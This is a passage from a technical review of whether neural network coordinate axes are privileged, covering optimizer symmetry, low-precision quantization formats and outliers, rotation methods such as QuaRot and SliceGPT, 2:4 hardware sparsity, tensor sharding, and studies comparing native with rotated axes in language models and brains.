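Rotating a plane by 90 degrees only swaps its axes and flips a sign. Adam's steps rotate in the same way, so any preferred directions must repeat every 90 degrees. These may be the axes or other directions, such as the diagonals. A steady gradient in one coordinate and only noise in the other would favor an axis, but steady gradients in both would move the two weights at the same rate, toward a diagonal.

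Jonasson's angles can't settle this, because they compare queries with keys and don't change when both rotate together. A more direct test would be to collect the phases of average keys before rotation, across many heads, and check whether they cluster at angles 90 degrees apart. If the clusters appeared with Adam but not with a rotation-equivariant optimizer such as Muon, Adam would be the likely cause.

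## Low-precision number formats

A computer stores each activation in a limited number of bits, so it has to round. It rounds each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector and then rounding it gives a different result from rounding it and then rotating it. The size of the difference depends on the format, especially on whether each number has its own exponent or shares a scale with others.

### One exponent for each number

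A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that selects a power of two, and a mantissa that selects one of several evenly spaced values between that power and the next. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has a 7-bit mantissa, so it has 128 values between 1 and 2 and another 128 between 16 and 32. The gaps between values grow with the numbers, so the rounding errors do too. A typical error is between 0.11% and 0.23% of the number, depending on where the number falls between two powers of two.

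The error in a whole vector is therefore also between about 0.11% and 0.23% of its length. Rotation preserves length, so it can change the typical error by at most a factor of two, except for vectors whose entries need no rounding. This is consistent with tests in which Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model's residual stream with little effect on its loss.

The two FP8 formats, E4M3 and E5M2, are named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Their relative rounding errors reach about 6% and 11%, respectively. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that training software typically uses E4M3 for activations and E5M2 for gradients, which need a wider range. Software usually multiplies a whole array by one scale before converting it to FP8, but this has little effect on the relative precision of most numbers, because E4M3 keeps its full relative precision down to about 1/29,000 of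 its largest value.

### One scale for many numbers

Integer quantization replaces each number x with an integer, and multiplying that integer by a step size s approximately recovers x. If M is the largest absolute value among the numbers that share the step, the symmetric b-bit version is

s = M/(2^(b−1) − 1), x_q = round(x/s).

With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, s is M/7. Any number can be off by up to s/2, however small it is. If the values are spread over several steps, the average squared error is about s²/12. Dividing by the average squared value gives

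relative squared error ≈ κ²/(12 × 7²) = κ²/588,

where κ is M divided by the root-mean-square of the values. *MixFP4* (2026) calls κ the crest factor. It is 1 when all d coordinates have the same absolute value and √d when only one is nonzero. A rotation leaves the root-mean-square unchanged but can change M, so in this approximation the error depends on the basis only through the crest factor.

Giving each activation coordinate its own scale would stop large coordinates from affecting the precision of the others, but hardware can't apply those scales efficiently in a matrix multiplication. For token i, output k is Σⱼ xᵢⱼwⱼₖ. A scale for each token or each output is the same for every term of the sum, so the hardware can add the integer products first and rescale the total. A scale for each input coordinate j varies between terms, so it can't be factored out. "Per-channel" scales therefore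 usually apply to the output channels of a weight matrix, while all coordinates of a token's activation vector share a scale.

### One coordinate of 20 and fifteen of 1

Suppose 16 coordinates share a scale, with one equal to 20 and the other fifteen equal to 1. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, the step is 20/7, or about 2.86. The large coordinate is exactly 7 steps. Each of the others is about a third of a step, so it rounds to 0. The total squared error is 15.

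A Hadamard matrix has entries of +1 and −1 and perpendicular rows, so dividing a 16-by-16 one by 4 gives a rotation. If its first row and column contain only +1, rotating a vector with a first coordinate of 20 and fifteen coordinates of 1 gives a first coordinate of (20 + 15)/4 = 8.75. Every other row starts with +1 and has eight entries of each sign, so its remaining fifteen entries add up to −1. The other fifteen rotated coordinates are therefore (20 − 1)/4 = 4.75.

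The step is now 8.75/7 = 1.25. Again, 8.75 is exactly 7 steps, while 4.75 rounds to 4 steps, which equal 5. The fifteen errors of 0.25 give a total squared error of about 0.94. Rotating back preserves this total and gives 20.94 for the large coordinate and 0.94 for each small one.

The rotation has no such benefit when each number has its own exponent. E4M3 can represent 20 and 1 exactly, so the original vector has no error, while the rotated vector has a squared error of 1.

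A shared scale thus penalizes a single coordinate that is much larger than the rest, and during training it discourages that kind of axis alignment, but not alignment in general. A vector with entries of +1 and −1 has the lowest possible crest factor, even if each coordinate represents its own feature. The vector (20, 0, ..., 0) has the highest, but it needs no rounding because its other entries are exactly zero.

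### Blocks of 32 and 16

A large coordinate causes less rounding error if fewer numbers share its scale. MXFP4 and NVFP4 divide each vector into short blocks with separate scales. Both store the numbers themselves in FP4, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

| Format | Numbers that share a scale | Type of scale | Dependence on the basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | None | Exponent in each number | Slight |
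| FP8 | Usually a whole array | Higher-precision number | Slight, except for very small values |
| 4-bit or 8-bit integers | A whole array or one token's vector | Higher-precision number | Strong |
| MXFP4 | 32 | Power of two | Strong within a block |
| NVFP4 | 16 | E4M3, plus one scale for the whole array | Strong within a block |

MX formats set a block's scale by dividing its largest absolute value by the largest power of two that the number format can represent, then rounding the result to a power of two (McLean, Prince and colleagues, 2026, *MXNorm*). NVFP4 also derives the scale from the block's maximum but can choose from more values. It rounds the scale up to the next E4M3 number, according to *Metis* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

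The 16-coordinate example fits into one NVFP4 block. Without the extra scale for the whole array, the block's scale is 20/6 rounded up to 3.5, and the squared error is about 9.4. The Hadamard rotation reduces the squared error to 1.0. In a 4,096-coordinate vector, the large value would make the step coarser only in its own block, whereas with one scale for the whole vector it would do so for every coordinate.

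*INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports crest factors with and without a Hadamard rotation. The last two columns of this table give κ²/588, calculated from the medians.

| Block size | Median crest factor, native | Median crest factor, rotated | Estimated 4-bit integer error, native | Estimated 4-bit integer error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 6.20 | 4.15 | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| 32 | 2.48 | 2.35 | 1.0% | 0.94% |
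| 16 | 2.16 | 2.10 | 0.79% | 0.75% |

With small blocks, rotation barely changes the median crest factor because most blocks contain no outlier. It has a larger effect on the highest crest factor, which falls from 3.16 to 2.21 for blocks of 16. This can change which format is best. In NVFP4-style blocks, *INT v.s. FP* finds that 4-bit integers are more accurate than FP4 when the crest factor is below 2.39, and after rotation the whole reported range is below that threshold.

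Block formats also make the order of the coordinates matter, because swapping two coordinates between blocks changes which numbers share a scale. Reordering coordinates within a block has no effect. Most other sources of basis privilege are unaffected by any reordering.

### Outliers in 8-bit models

Quantizing a trained model can reveal basis privilege in the form of large coordinates that training has already produced. Rounding during training could also affect which coordinates become large. The best-known evidence is for the first effect.

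In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied why 8-bit integers worked in small language models but failed in larger ones. They called a coordinate an outlier feature if it reached an absolute value of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

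The table gives perplexity on web text for several ways of running the same trained models.

| Method | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit integers, one scale per array | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit integers, separate scales for tokens and outputs | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Same, with outlier coordinates in 16 bits | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

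Giving each token its own scale helped only partly, because the same coordinates are large for most tokens. Keeping at most seven coordinates in 16-bit precision restored the full performance of the 13-billion-parameter model. This fix works only because the outliers lie on native axes. A rotated basis would spread them over all coordinates, leaving no small set to keep in 16-bit precision.

The outliers seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew. The share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the increase was gradual when plotted against perplexity instead of size. Model size may therefore be only one of several factors, along with the amount and quality of the training data.

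Dettmers and colleagues also set the outlier coordinates to zero, which raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. The model therefore depends on the large values, but they may not carry information about the input. The random coordinates were much smaller, so removing them changed the vectors far less. Almost all the outliers were also consistently positive or negative, so setting them to zero removed a large offset that later layers may have relied on. Replacing each outlier with its average would keep the offset but remove any information about the input, which would separate the two effects.

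### SmoothQuant, QuaRot and SpinQuant

SmoothQuant reduces outliers by rescaling single coordinates. It divides activation coordinate j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *SmoothRot*, give the formula as

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α),

where Xⱼ contains the activations of coordinate j, Wⱼ contains the weights that multiply it, and α determines how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. Suppose two coordinates have maximum activations of 20 and 1, and both have a maximum weight of 0.2. With α = 0.5, their maximum activations become 2 and 0.45. The ratio between them falls from 20 to about 4.5, but the weights now differ by the same ratio. Like the 16-bit fix, SmoothQuant relies on outliers staying in the same coordinates.

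After folding the normalization gains into the weights, QuaRot spreads outliers out with a random Hadamard rotation, while SpinQuant learns the rotation. Such methods have to respect the symmetries of each part of the network, as shown by the SpinQuant-based pipeline in *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

| Activations | Where the rotation takes place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | In the neighboring weights | Layers read and write through linear maps |
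| A head's values | In the value and output weights | The basis inside the head is free |
| Queries and keys | During each run, after the rotary embedding | A general rotation doesn't commute with the position rotations |
| Hidden units of a gated MLP | During each run, after the product | Rotations don't commute with entrywise multiplication |

In exact arithmetic, none of these rotations changes the model's output. Czakó and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama 2 7B at 16 bits. With all weights and activations in 4 bits, perplexity was 8.33 with QuaRot and simple rounding, 6.11 with QuaRot and more careful rounding of the weights, and 6.32 with SpinQuant's learned rotations. Their paper gives no figure for an unrotated 4-bit model, so these results don't show how much of the performance is due to the rotation.

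QuaRot and SpinQuant show that trained models tolerate a rotation of the residual stream, even with coarse rounding, but they don't show that the original axes were meaningless. The weights could absorb the rotation even if every coordinate of the stream represented one readable feature. Both methods also rotate the hidden units of MLP layers, whose axes the architecture certainly privileges, and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix.

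### When rotation makes the error worse

Rotation can increase the error if an outlier is extreme. If the large coordinate in the 16-coordinate example is 200 instead of 20, direct quantization still has a squared error of 15, because the fifteen small values still round to zero. After the Hadamard rotation, one coordinate is 53.75 and the other fifteen are 49.75, and rounding them gives a squared error of about 203. Rotating back gives 186 for the outlier instead of 200.

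Czakó and colleagues describe hidden units in gated MLP layers that can exceed 1,000 on a few tokens, such as periods and line breaks. They rescale these units before rotating them. The rescaling adds no computation at run time, because it can be folded into the up weights. It lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 8.33 to 7.51 with simple rounding, but gave no improvement with more careful rounding.

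Wang and colleagues first rotate the activations so that the main outlier direction lies on an axis. A Hadamard rotation then turns the resulting large coordinate into nearly the same offset on every coordinate in a group, and asymmetric quantization, whose range can start at any value, removes the offset. In the example, 4-bit asymmetric quantization has a squared error of 0.04 for an outlier of 20 and 0.22 for one of 200. The example is unusually favorable because the rotated vector has only two different values.

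How much accuracy a model loses to quantization is a poor test for outliers. Vlassis and colleagues trained 760-million-parameter models to the same loss with different optimizers and converted them to 4-bit integers without rotation. The model trained with Shampoo had the highest max-median ratio but kept the highest accuracy, 59.3%, while the model trained with Muon had the lowest ratio and fell to 50.0%. Neither this ratio nor kurtosis, both measured near the model's output, predicted accuracy after quantization. Most of the error in a typical layer was amplified error from earlier layers rather than new rounding error.

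### Rounding during training

Large coordinates are a serious problem for low-precision training. In one gradient matrix from LLaMA-3 8B, Cao and colleagues found that a 4-bit block format rounded nearly half of the values to zero. *AdaHOP* (2026) links outliers to loss spikes and slower convergence. Keeping coordinates at similar sizes would avoid some of this damage, but training may not strongly encourage a network to do so.

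One reason is how training methods calculate gradients. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true derivative is no help in training. The usual substitute, called the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as if it left each number unchanged. In its simplest form, this estimator omits the largest coordinate's effect on the rounding step size of the others. An outlier may therefore raise the loss without the gradient directly reflecting the benefit of shrinking it.

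Some low-precision training methods also rotate vectors before rounding them. Vlassis and colleagues applied a Hadamard transform to the inputs and weights of each linear layer in their quantized training runs. With a shared scale, rounding error is then larger for vectors with one large coordinate in the rotated basis. The transform spreads a single large native coordinate evenly across the rotated coordinates, so the vector has a low crest factor when it is rounded. Such training probably does little to discourage native outliers.

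Outliers form during 4-bit training. Dong and colleagues tracked activations while training language models in NVFP4 with AdamW, including a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with softmax attention and a 1.3-billion-parameter model with gated linear attention. From about step 400 to step 5,400, large spikes moved from one channel to another. They later settled into a small set of fixed "hot channels". The drifting phase would cover roughly the first third of a 60-billion-token run, which takes about 15,000 steps.

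The early drift suggests that no particular channel is predetermined to become an outlier, as expected if the order of coordinates is arbitrary. The later fixed channels show that shared scales for blocks of 16 don't prevent persistent outliers. However, the training recipe kept the last four layers and some other operations in higher precision and applied random Hadamard rotations in the backward pass, so the pressure against outliers was weaker than if every operation had used plain NVFP4.

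Because the hot channels stay in place, Dong and colleagues could identify them and correct part of their rounding error. The correction reduced the linear-attention model's gap in loss between NVFP4 and BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%.

*TetraJet-v2* (2025) describes outlier channels as stable much earlier. Its method selects channels by adding up each one's activation sizes over about 50 steps, starting when training is 1% complete, and then keeps that selection. In a 15,000-step run, the count would start around step 150, well before the spikes in Dong and colleagues' models settled. The two accounts may still be compatible, because a total over 50 steps smooths out brief spikes. The method also typically selects 10% of the channels when it keeps them in FP8, so its selection can include channels that become important later.

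No published experiment appears to train the same model in high and low precision and compare how well its coordinates align with features. Dong and colleagues come closest by plotting the largest activation of one gating projection under BF16 and NVFP4. This plot can show whether precision affects the size of an outlier, but not whether it affects the alignment of the other coordinates. The projection also feeds an elementwise function, so its axes are privileged at either precision.

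Low precision may increase privilege inside attention heads. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained models with FP8 attention, the learned gains of the query-key normalization grew out of control, and the loss diverged. Holding the gains constant made training much more stable. Such growth privileges the query-key axes only if it makes the gains more unequal across coordinates, and the published results don't include that comparison.

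## Hardware sparsity patterns and memory layout

Low-precision formats reduce the work in each multiplication, and sparsity patterns let a chip skip some multiplications. Ordinary matrix hardware still multiplies zeros, so zeros save time only if they follow a pattern the chip supports. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, that pattern is 2:4 sparsity, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four consecutive weights. The software stores the other two weights with a record of their positions, and the chip multiplies only those. In theory, this doubles the speed. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical speedup of 1.5 to 1.7 times for 8-bit multiplications.

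The groups run along the inputs of a weight matrix. Each row computes one output, so each output can use at most two of every four neighboring input coordinates, or channels. Different rows can keep different pairs, so the rule doesn't remove any coordinate from the network.

### What a group of four privileges

Suppose a row contains the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, followed by four weights of 0.1, and pruning keeps the two largest weights in each group of four. It removes 2 and 1 from the first group and two weights of 0.1 from the second, and the squares of the removed weights sum to 5.02. If the channels are reordered so that the groups are 4, 3, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, 1, 0.1, 0.1, pruning removes only the four weights of 0.1, and the sum falls to 0.04.

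Rotating the weights also changes how much pruning removes. A row of four weights of 0.5 loses half its squared length to pruning. A Hadamard rotation turns it into (1, 0, 0, 0), which already satisfies the rule. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) uses this effect by rotating weights and inputs together before pruning, which changes the importance scores used to choose which weights to keep. A single rotation has to suit every row of the matrix, so real gains are smaller than in this example.

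The only invertible changes of basis that keep every valid 2:4 pattern valid are rescaling channels, reordering them within a group, and swapping whole groups. The rule therefore privileges both the native axes and their division into groups. *Channel Permutations for N:M Sparsity* (Pool and Yu, 2021) counts 35 ways to divide 8 channels into groups of four, and about 2.6 million ways for 16 channels.

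Group membership depends only on storage order, and in an ordinary hidden layer unit 5 is no more closely connected to unit 6 than to unit 600. *Learnable Permutation for Structured Sparsity on Transformer Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes transformer channels as "initially ordered arbitrarily". A group has no meaning unless the sparsity rule, or something else that depends on the order, acts during training.

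### Reordering channels before pruning

Pool and Yu search for the grouping of channels that preserves the most weight magnitude. For each pair of groups, their algorithm tests all 35 ways to divide the channels between the two. It then makes the change that increases the preserved magnitude most, and repeats. When no change helps, it swaps two random channels and tries again.

The new order adds no work at run time if the previous layer produces its outputs in that order, so Pool and Yu also reorder the rows of the previous weight matrix. Biases and BatchNorm parameters move with their channels. Layers that read the same vector must share one order. This constrains a residual stream more than the hidden layer of a gated MLP, because many layers share the residual stream, while only the gate, up and down matrices must use the same order for the hidden layer.

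The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, in percentage points relative to the dense network.

| Network | Dense accuracy | Pruned in default order | Pruned after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 71.55% | −1.98 | +0.01 |
| MobileNet v3 (small) | 67.67% | −2.73 | +0.10 |
| SqueezeNet v1.0 | 58.09% | −4.01 | +0.60 |
| EfficientNet B0 | 77.25% | −1.27 | +0.04 |
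| ResNet-50 | 76.16% | +0.05 | +0.13 |

Reordering recovered all the accuracy that the small networks had lost to pruning, while ResNet-50 had lost none even without reordering. Pool and Yu repeated the full training run after pruning but did not train the dense networks a second time, so the pruned networks' slight gains over the dense ones are not evidence that sparsity helps.

Language models are usually pruned without retraining, and the damage is much greater. *PermLLM* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from Wanda, which scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input coordinate. It learns a channel order that keeps the pruned model's output close to the original's, rather than one that maximizes the total score of the surviving weights. To limit the search, it moves channels only within blocks of 64. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

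| Model | Dense | Wanda, default order | Wanda, order that maximizes the score | Wanda, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.86 | 16.29 | 15.28 | 14.27 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.47 | 12.16 | 11.00 | 9.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 6.24 | 23.42 | 21.09 | 14.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 7.74 | 24.44 | 18.76 | 13.58 |

In Qwen-2.5, the learned order removed about 65% of the increase in perplexity without changing the value of any surviving weight, so much of the damage came from how the channels were grouped. The reordered models still performed much worse than the unpruned ones. LLaMA-3.1's average score on five benchmarks was 59.3% before pruning, 38.9% after pruning in the default order and 43.3% after pruning in the learned order.

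### Patterns applied after training and during it

A 2:4 pattern applied to a finished model can't have influenced what its units learned. The language model results above therefore show how the weights happen to be arranged, but are not evidence that 2:4 hardware gives coordinates a meaning. Pool and Yu's networks are an intermediate case, since their units formed without the 2:4 pattern and then adapted to it during retraining.

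A sparsity pattern enforced during training could affect which features the units represent. If each output can use at most two units from a group of four, training might place features that are often used together in different groups. Group membership would then reflect what the units do, even though their initial order was arbitrary.

Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, trained Llama-style models with 2:4 weights in the MLP layers. Plain pruning makes the loss jump whenever one weight replaces another in the top two of its group, so they used soft thresholding, which subtracts the second-smallest absolute value in each group from the absolute values of the larger two and sets the smaller two to zero. The group 4, 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 0, 0, and a weight that enters the top two starts from zero. Which weights survive can change at every step, but the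 groups stay the same.

In a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.758 with dense training, 2.784 with a sparse first MLP matrix and 2.844 with both matrices sparse. To close the gap, Madhyastha and colleagues ended training with dense steps. When they combined this with sparse activations, the loss was 2.755 at 1 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it was 1.866, compared with 1.863 for dense training. The larger model trained for 10,000 sparse steps and then 38,000 dense steps, and the dense steps could have erased any organization by group.

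These results cover loss and benchmark scores, not what the units represent. A suitable test would check whether units in the same group are active together less often than units in random groups of four, and compare the result with a densely trained model. This would do for storage order what a rotation control does for the basis.

*SHUFFLESPARSE* (2025) learns a permutation of the channels together with structured sparse weights, both when training from scratch and when pruning language models. It argues that without permutations, sparsity along fixed axes limits how many dimensions a layer can effectively use. Training then determines which channels are grouped together, though the grouping may reflect only which arrangement loses the least to sparsity.

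### 2:4 sparsity in activations

Haziza and colleagues applied the rule to activations instead of weights. They used squared ReLU in the MLP layers, which left 84% to 98% of the hidden values at zero in a 7-billion-parameter model. For each token, they kept the two largest values in each group of four neighboring units. This discarded about 1% of the nonzero values, because few groups had more than two.

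That figure is close to what an arbitrary ordering of the units would give. If each unit were active on 10% of tokens, independently of its neighbors, the rule would discard about 0.95% of the nonzero values. This check is rough because the share of active units varies between layers.

The order of tokens, by contrast, carries information. One multiplication in the backward pass sums over tokens, so the hardware applies its rule to groups of four consecutive tokens for the same unit. A unit that is inactive on 99% of tokens may still be active on ten in a row, and the rule would discard four of those ten values. Haziza and colleagues therefore shuffled the tokens before each MLP layer and restored their order afterward. They also exempted from the rule the 5% of units that were active too often.

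They tested this with simulated 2:4 sparsity in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their table labels the results perplexity, but the values look like losses: 2.651 with dense training, 2.652 with the full recipe and 2.919 without shuffling the tokens. Shuffling was therefore needed to nearly match dense training. The forward pass did not require reordering the units.

The squared ReLU already privileges the hidden axes. The 2:4 rule adds competition between neighboring units, because a unit's value can be set to zero when two others in its group are larger. The rule discards so few values that it probably has little effect on what units learn.

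Madhyastha and colleagues also used a sparsity pattern with meaningful groups. To exploit activation sparsity above 90%, they clustered hidden units by the similarity of their input weights, rather than by storage position, and sent each token only to selected clusters. These clusters resemble the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer.

### Deleting coordinates with and without a rotation

Structured pruning removes whole coordinates, which leaves smaller dense matrices that any hardware can multiply quickly. The basis then determines what the network loses. Suppose an activation vector is always either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Deleting either coordinate removes half the squared length. After a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate is ±√2 and the second is always 0, so deleting the second loses nothing.

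Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, apply this idea to the residual stream:

1. Convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm and fold the gains into the weights, so that the stream can rotate freely.
2. Run sample text through the model and calculate the principal directions of the activations at each block.
3. Rotate the stream so that its coordinates follow those directions, from the largest variation to the smallest.
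4. Delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

The principal directions differ between blocks, so each block needs its own rotation. Converting the residual path from one basis to the next then requires an extra matrix that can't be merged into the existing weights. *ProcrustesGPT* suggests compressing these extra matrices as well.

The table compares SliceGPT with SparseGPT, a method that prunes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. It gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

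| Method | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| SliceGPT, 10% of coordinates deleted | 5.89 | 3.69 |
| SliceGPT, 25% deleted | 7.24 | 4.60 |
| SliceGPT, 30% deleted | 8.12 | 5.05 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 8.69 | 4.98 |

The sliced models keep more parameters than the 2:4 models, so the comparison is not at equal size. Zou and colleagues also report a perplexity of 11.12 for SparseGPT on LLaMA-2 7B, perhaps because they calibrated it on different text.

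Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to compare SliceGPT with deleting the native columns or rows that had the smallest norm, but perplexity rose into the thousands after they deleted just a few. The principal directions that SliceGPT uses minimize the squared error from deletion by definition, so they would do at least as well on that measure even if every native coordinate represented one readable feature. A low norm is also a crude guide to importance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the native axes are meaningless and the principal directions are the real ones. Deleting randomly rotated coordinates would be a better control, because it would show whether the native axes differ from arbitrary ones.

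Other methods delete native coordinates and rotate afterward. *RCPU* (2025) removes columns from a weight matrix, then finds the rotation that brings the remaining output closest to the original. *COEC* (2026) rotates on both sides of the matrix and adds an overall scale. These rotations can realign what is left but can't restore information that only the deleted coordinates carried.

SliceGPT's approach doesn't extend to the hidden units of an MLP layer, because their basis can't be rotated freely. A method that shrinks the hidden layer without changing its activation function has to delete some of the original units.

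### Splitting tensors over devices and tiles

Large models don't fit on one chip, so software divides their tensors into shards on different devices, and each device processes its shard in smaller tiles. For a matrix multiplication, this has no effect on the basis. If the input x has two parts, then

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂,

and adding the two results gives the same output wherever the boundary lies. The order of the additions can change the last digits, but this is ordinary rounding error. RMSNorm also survives the split if the devices share their sums of squares before dividing.

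The basis does matter if each device applies a nonlinear operation to its own shard separately. Suppose two devices each hold two of the coordinates (3, 0, 1, 0) and divide them by their own root mean square. The result is (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0), which loses the original ratio of 3 to 1. Rotations within a device still commute with this operation, but rotations across devices don't. Such a layer would privilege each shard as a subspace, much as attention privileges each head. For 4,096 coordinates split evenly across 8 devices, the rotations that commute with the operation would have 1,046,528 parameters, compared with 8,386,560 for rotations of the full space.

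The same distinction applies to optimizers. Adam treats each weight separately, so distributing its running averages over devices doesn't change its updates. Muon's update, however, depends on the whole momentum matrix. In the earlier example with the single column (1, 0.1), Muon's step followed the gradient's direction. If two devices each held one row and ran Muon on that row alone, the combined step would be (1, 1), the same as Adam's first step. Sharding Muon this way could therefore give a rotation-equivariant optimizer preferred axes.

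McLean and colleagues' MXNorm layer is a published example of a blockwise operation. It estimates the root mean square by averaging the largest absolute values that MX formats already compute for each block of 32 coordinates, then multiplying by a constant. The estimate is accurate when the coordinates behave like independent samples from one distribution, but otherwise it depends on the storage order. For example, if 32 of 1,024 coordinates equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the average maximum is 1 when each nonzero value is in a different block and 1/32 when they are all in the same block. The true root mean square is the same in both cases.

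In models with 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.684 with this version of MXNorm and 2.692 with RMSNorm, a difference within the variation between runs. McLean and colleagues calculate gradients with the RMSNorm formula, so the gradients don't directly account for how the block maxima depend on individual coordinates. This probably weakens any pressure for features to become organized by block, but we can't tell from loss curves whether some organization develops anyway.

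## Whether single-coordinate statistics carry meaning in trained networks

A privileged axis may carry no information about the input, as in the earlier example of a coordinate that equals 20 on every token. Researchers test for meaning by checking whether single coordinates match something outside the layer better than rotated axes do.

De Varda and colleagues have run the broadest such test on language models. They used the axis-matching score, which pairs each target unit with the one coordinate that correlates best with it. They applied it to the residual streams of 12 models from the GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention layers.

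### Other models, brains and linguistic features

Using 627 sentences, de Varda and colleagues first compared the residual stream of Pythia-160M with those of the other models and of a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. Native axes scored 0.27 on average and randomly rotated axes 0.25, which means that a single coordinate explains about 7% of the variance of a unit in the other model in the native basis and about 6% after rotation. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, yet rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the scores of unrelated models, so a shared architecture improves the overall match without increasing the advantage of the native axes.

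The second target was the human brain, recorded while people read the same sentences. The recordings used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small volumes of tissue called voxels. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models lost alignment in both. The scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131. Each voxel also pools very many neurons, so these results concern the axes of the scan rather than the tuning of single neurons.

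The third group of targets consisted of linguistic features. Three were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and two were sets of human ratings of words.

| Feature | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical sentences (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
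| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings of emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The gap was significant in eight of the 12 grammar tests, and it tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules such as those for quantifiers. De Varda and colleagues also checked four depths for each of eight targets, and the average gap favored the native axes in all 32 cases.

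### The distance to the best rotation

For every target and every model, the best rotation scored higher than the native axes. The gap was moderate for brain responses. Using all voxels in the language regions, de Varda and colleagues found scores of 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random to best.

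The distance was much larger for linguistic features, but this comparison sets a high bar for the native basis. For a single label, a rotation only has to align one axis with the direction of the best linear readout, so the best rotation does about as well as a regression on the whole layer. The native basis could match it only if the feature had its own coordinate.

De Varda and colleagues also fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks at once, to test whether the high scores depended on choosing a new rotation for each feature. No task's score changed by more than 0.015. This is weak evidence for a hidden set of correct axes, because the 16 tasks contain only 23 target dimensions and the models have at least 768 coordinates, so a rotation has ample room to give each target its own axis. Fitting the rotation to some features and testing it on unrelated ones would show whether the new axes are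 better in general.

In every model, the readout weights for both labels and ratings also had higher kurtosis across native coordinates than across rotated ones, so a few native coordinates carried a disproportionate share of the readout. The researchers suggest that sparse readouts might reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

### Growth during training

De Varda and colleagues used published checkpoints from throughout Pythia's training to track the gap between native and random axes over time. For each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they compared two differently seeded models at 29 checkpoints. Before training, the gap averaged 0.003, which is not significantly different from zero. By the last checkpoint, it averaged 0.014 and had grown in all five sizes.

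This growth did not simply follow the overall similarity of the models. In the four larger sizes, the native and random scores both peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then dropped and partly recovered, while the difference between them slowly widened. A rotation-invariant measure of similarity kept rising throughout training in the two largest models. A raw matching score can therefore fall while both the privilege of the axes and the similarity of the representations increase.

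Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens, whereas outlier channels in the models Dong and colleagues tracked had already settled after roughly 20 billion. The models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the timing is weak evidence that the gap is not just a by-product of outliers.

The study does not establish what causes the gap, because it includes no pair of models that differ only in optimizer, normalization or activation function. The Mamba results make it unlikely that attention is required, and the near-zero gap before training suggests that the architecture contributes little without learning. De Varda and colleagues name Adam as a possible source.

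The scores also don't show how many coordinates produce the gap. Several target units may share one source coordinate, so a gap of 0.02 could come from a slight advantage for most coordinates or a large advantage for a few. The measurements cover only the residual stream, not hidden units, attention heads or rotary planes.

### Image networks and sensory cortex

The evidence that native axes are meaningful is stronger in vision and hearing than in language models. Khosla and colleagues examined recordings from several brain systems, along with convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues report that the native basis is much closer to the best rotation in these systems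 than in language models.

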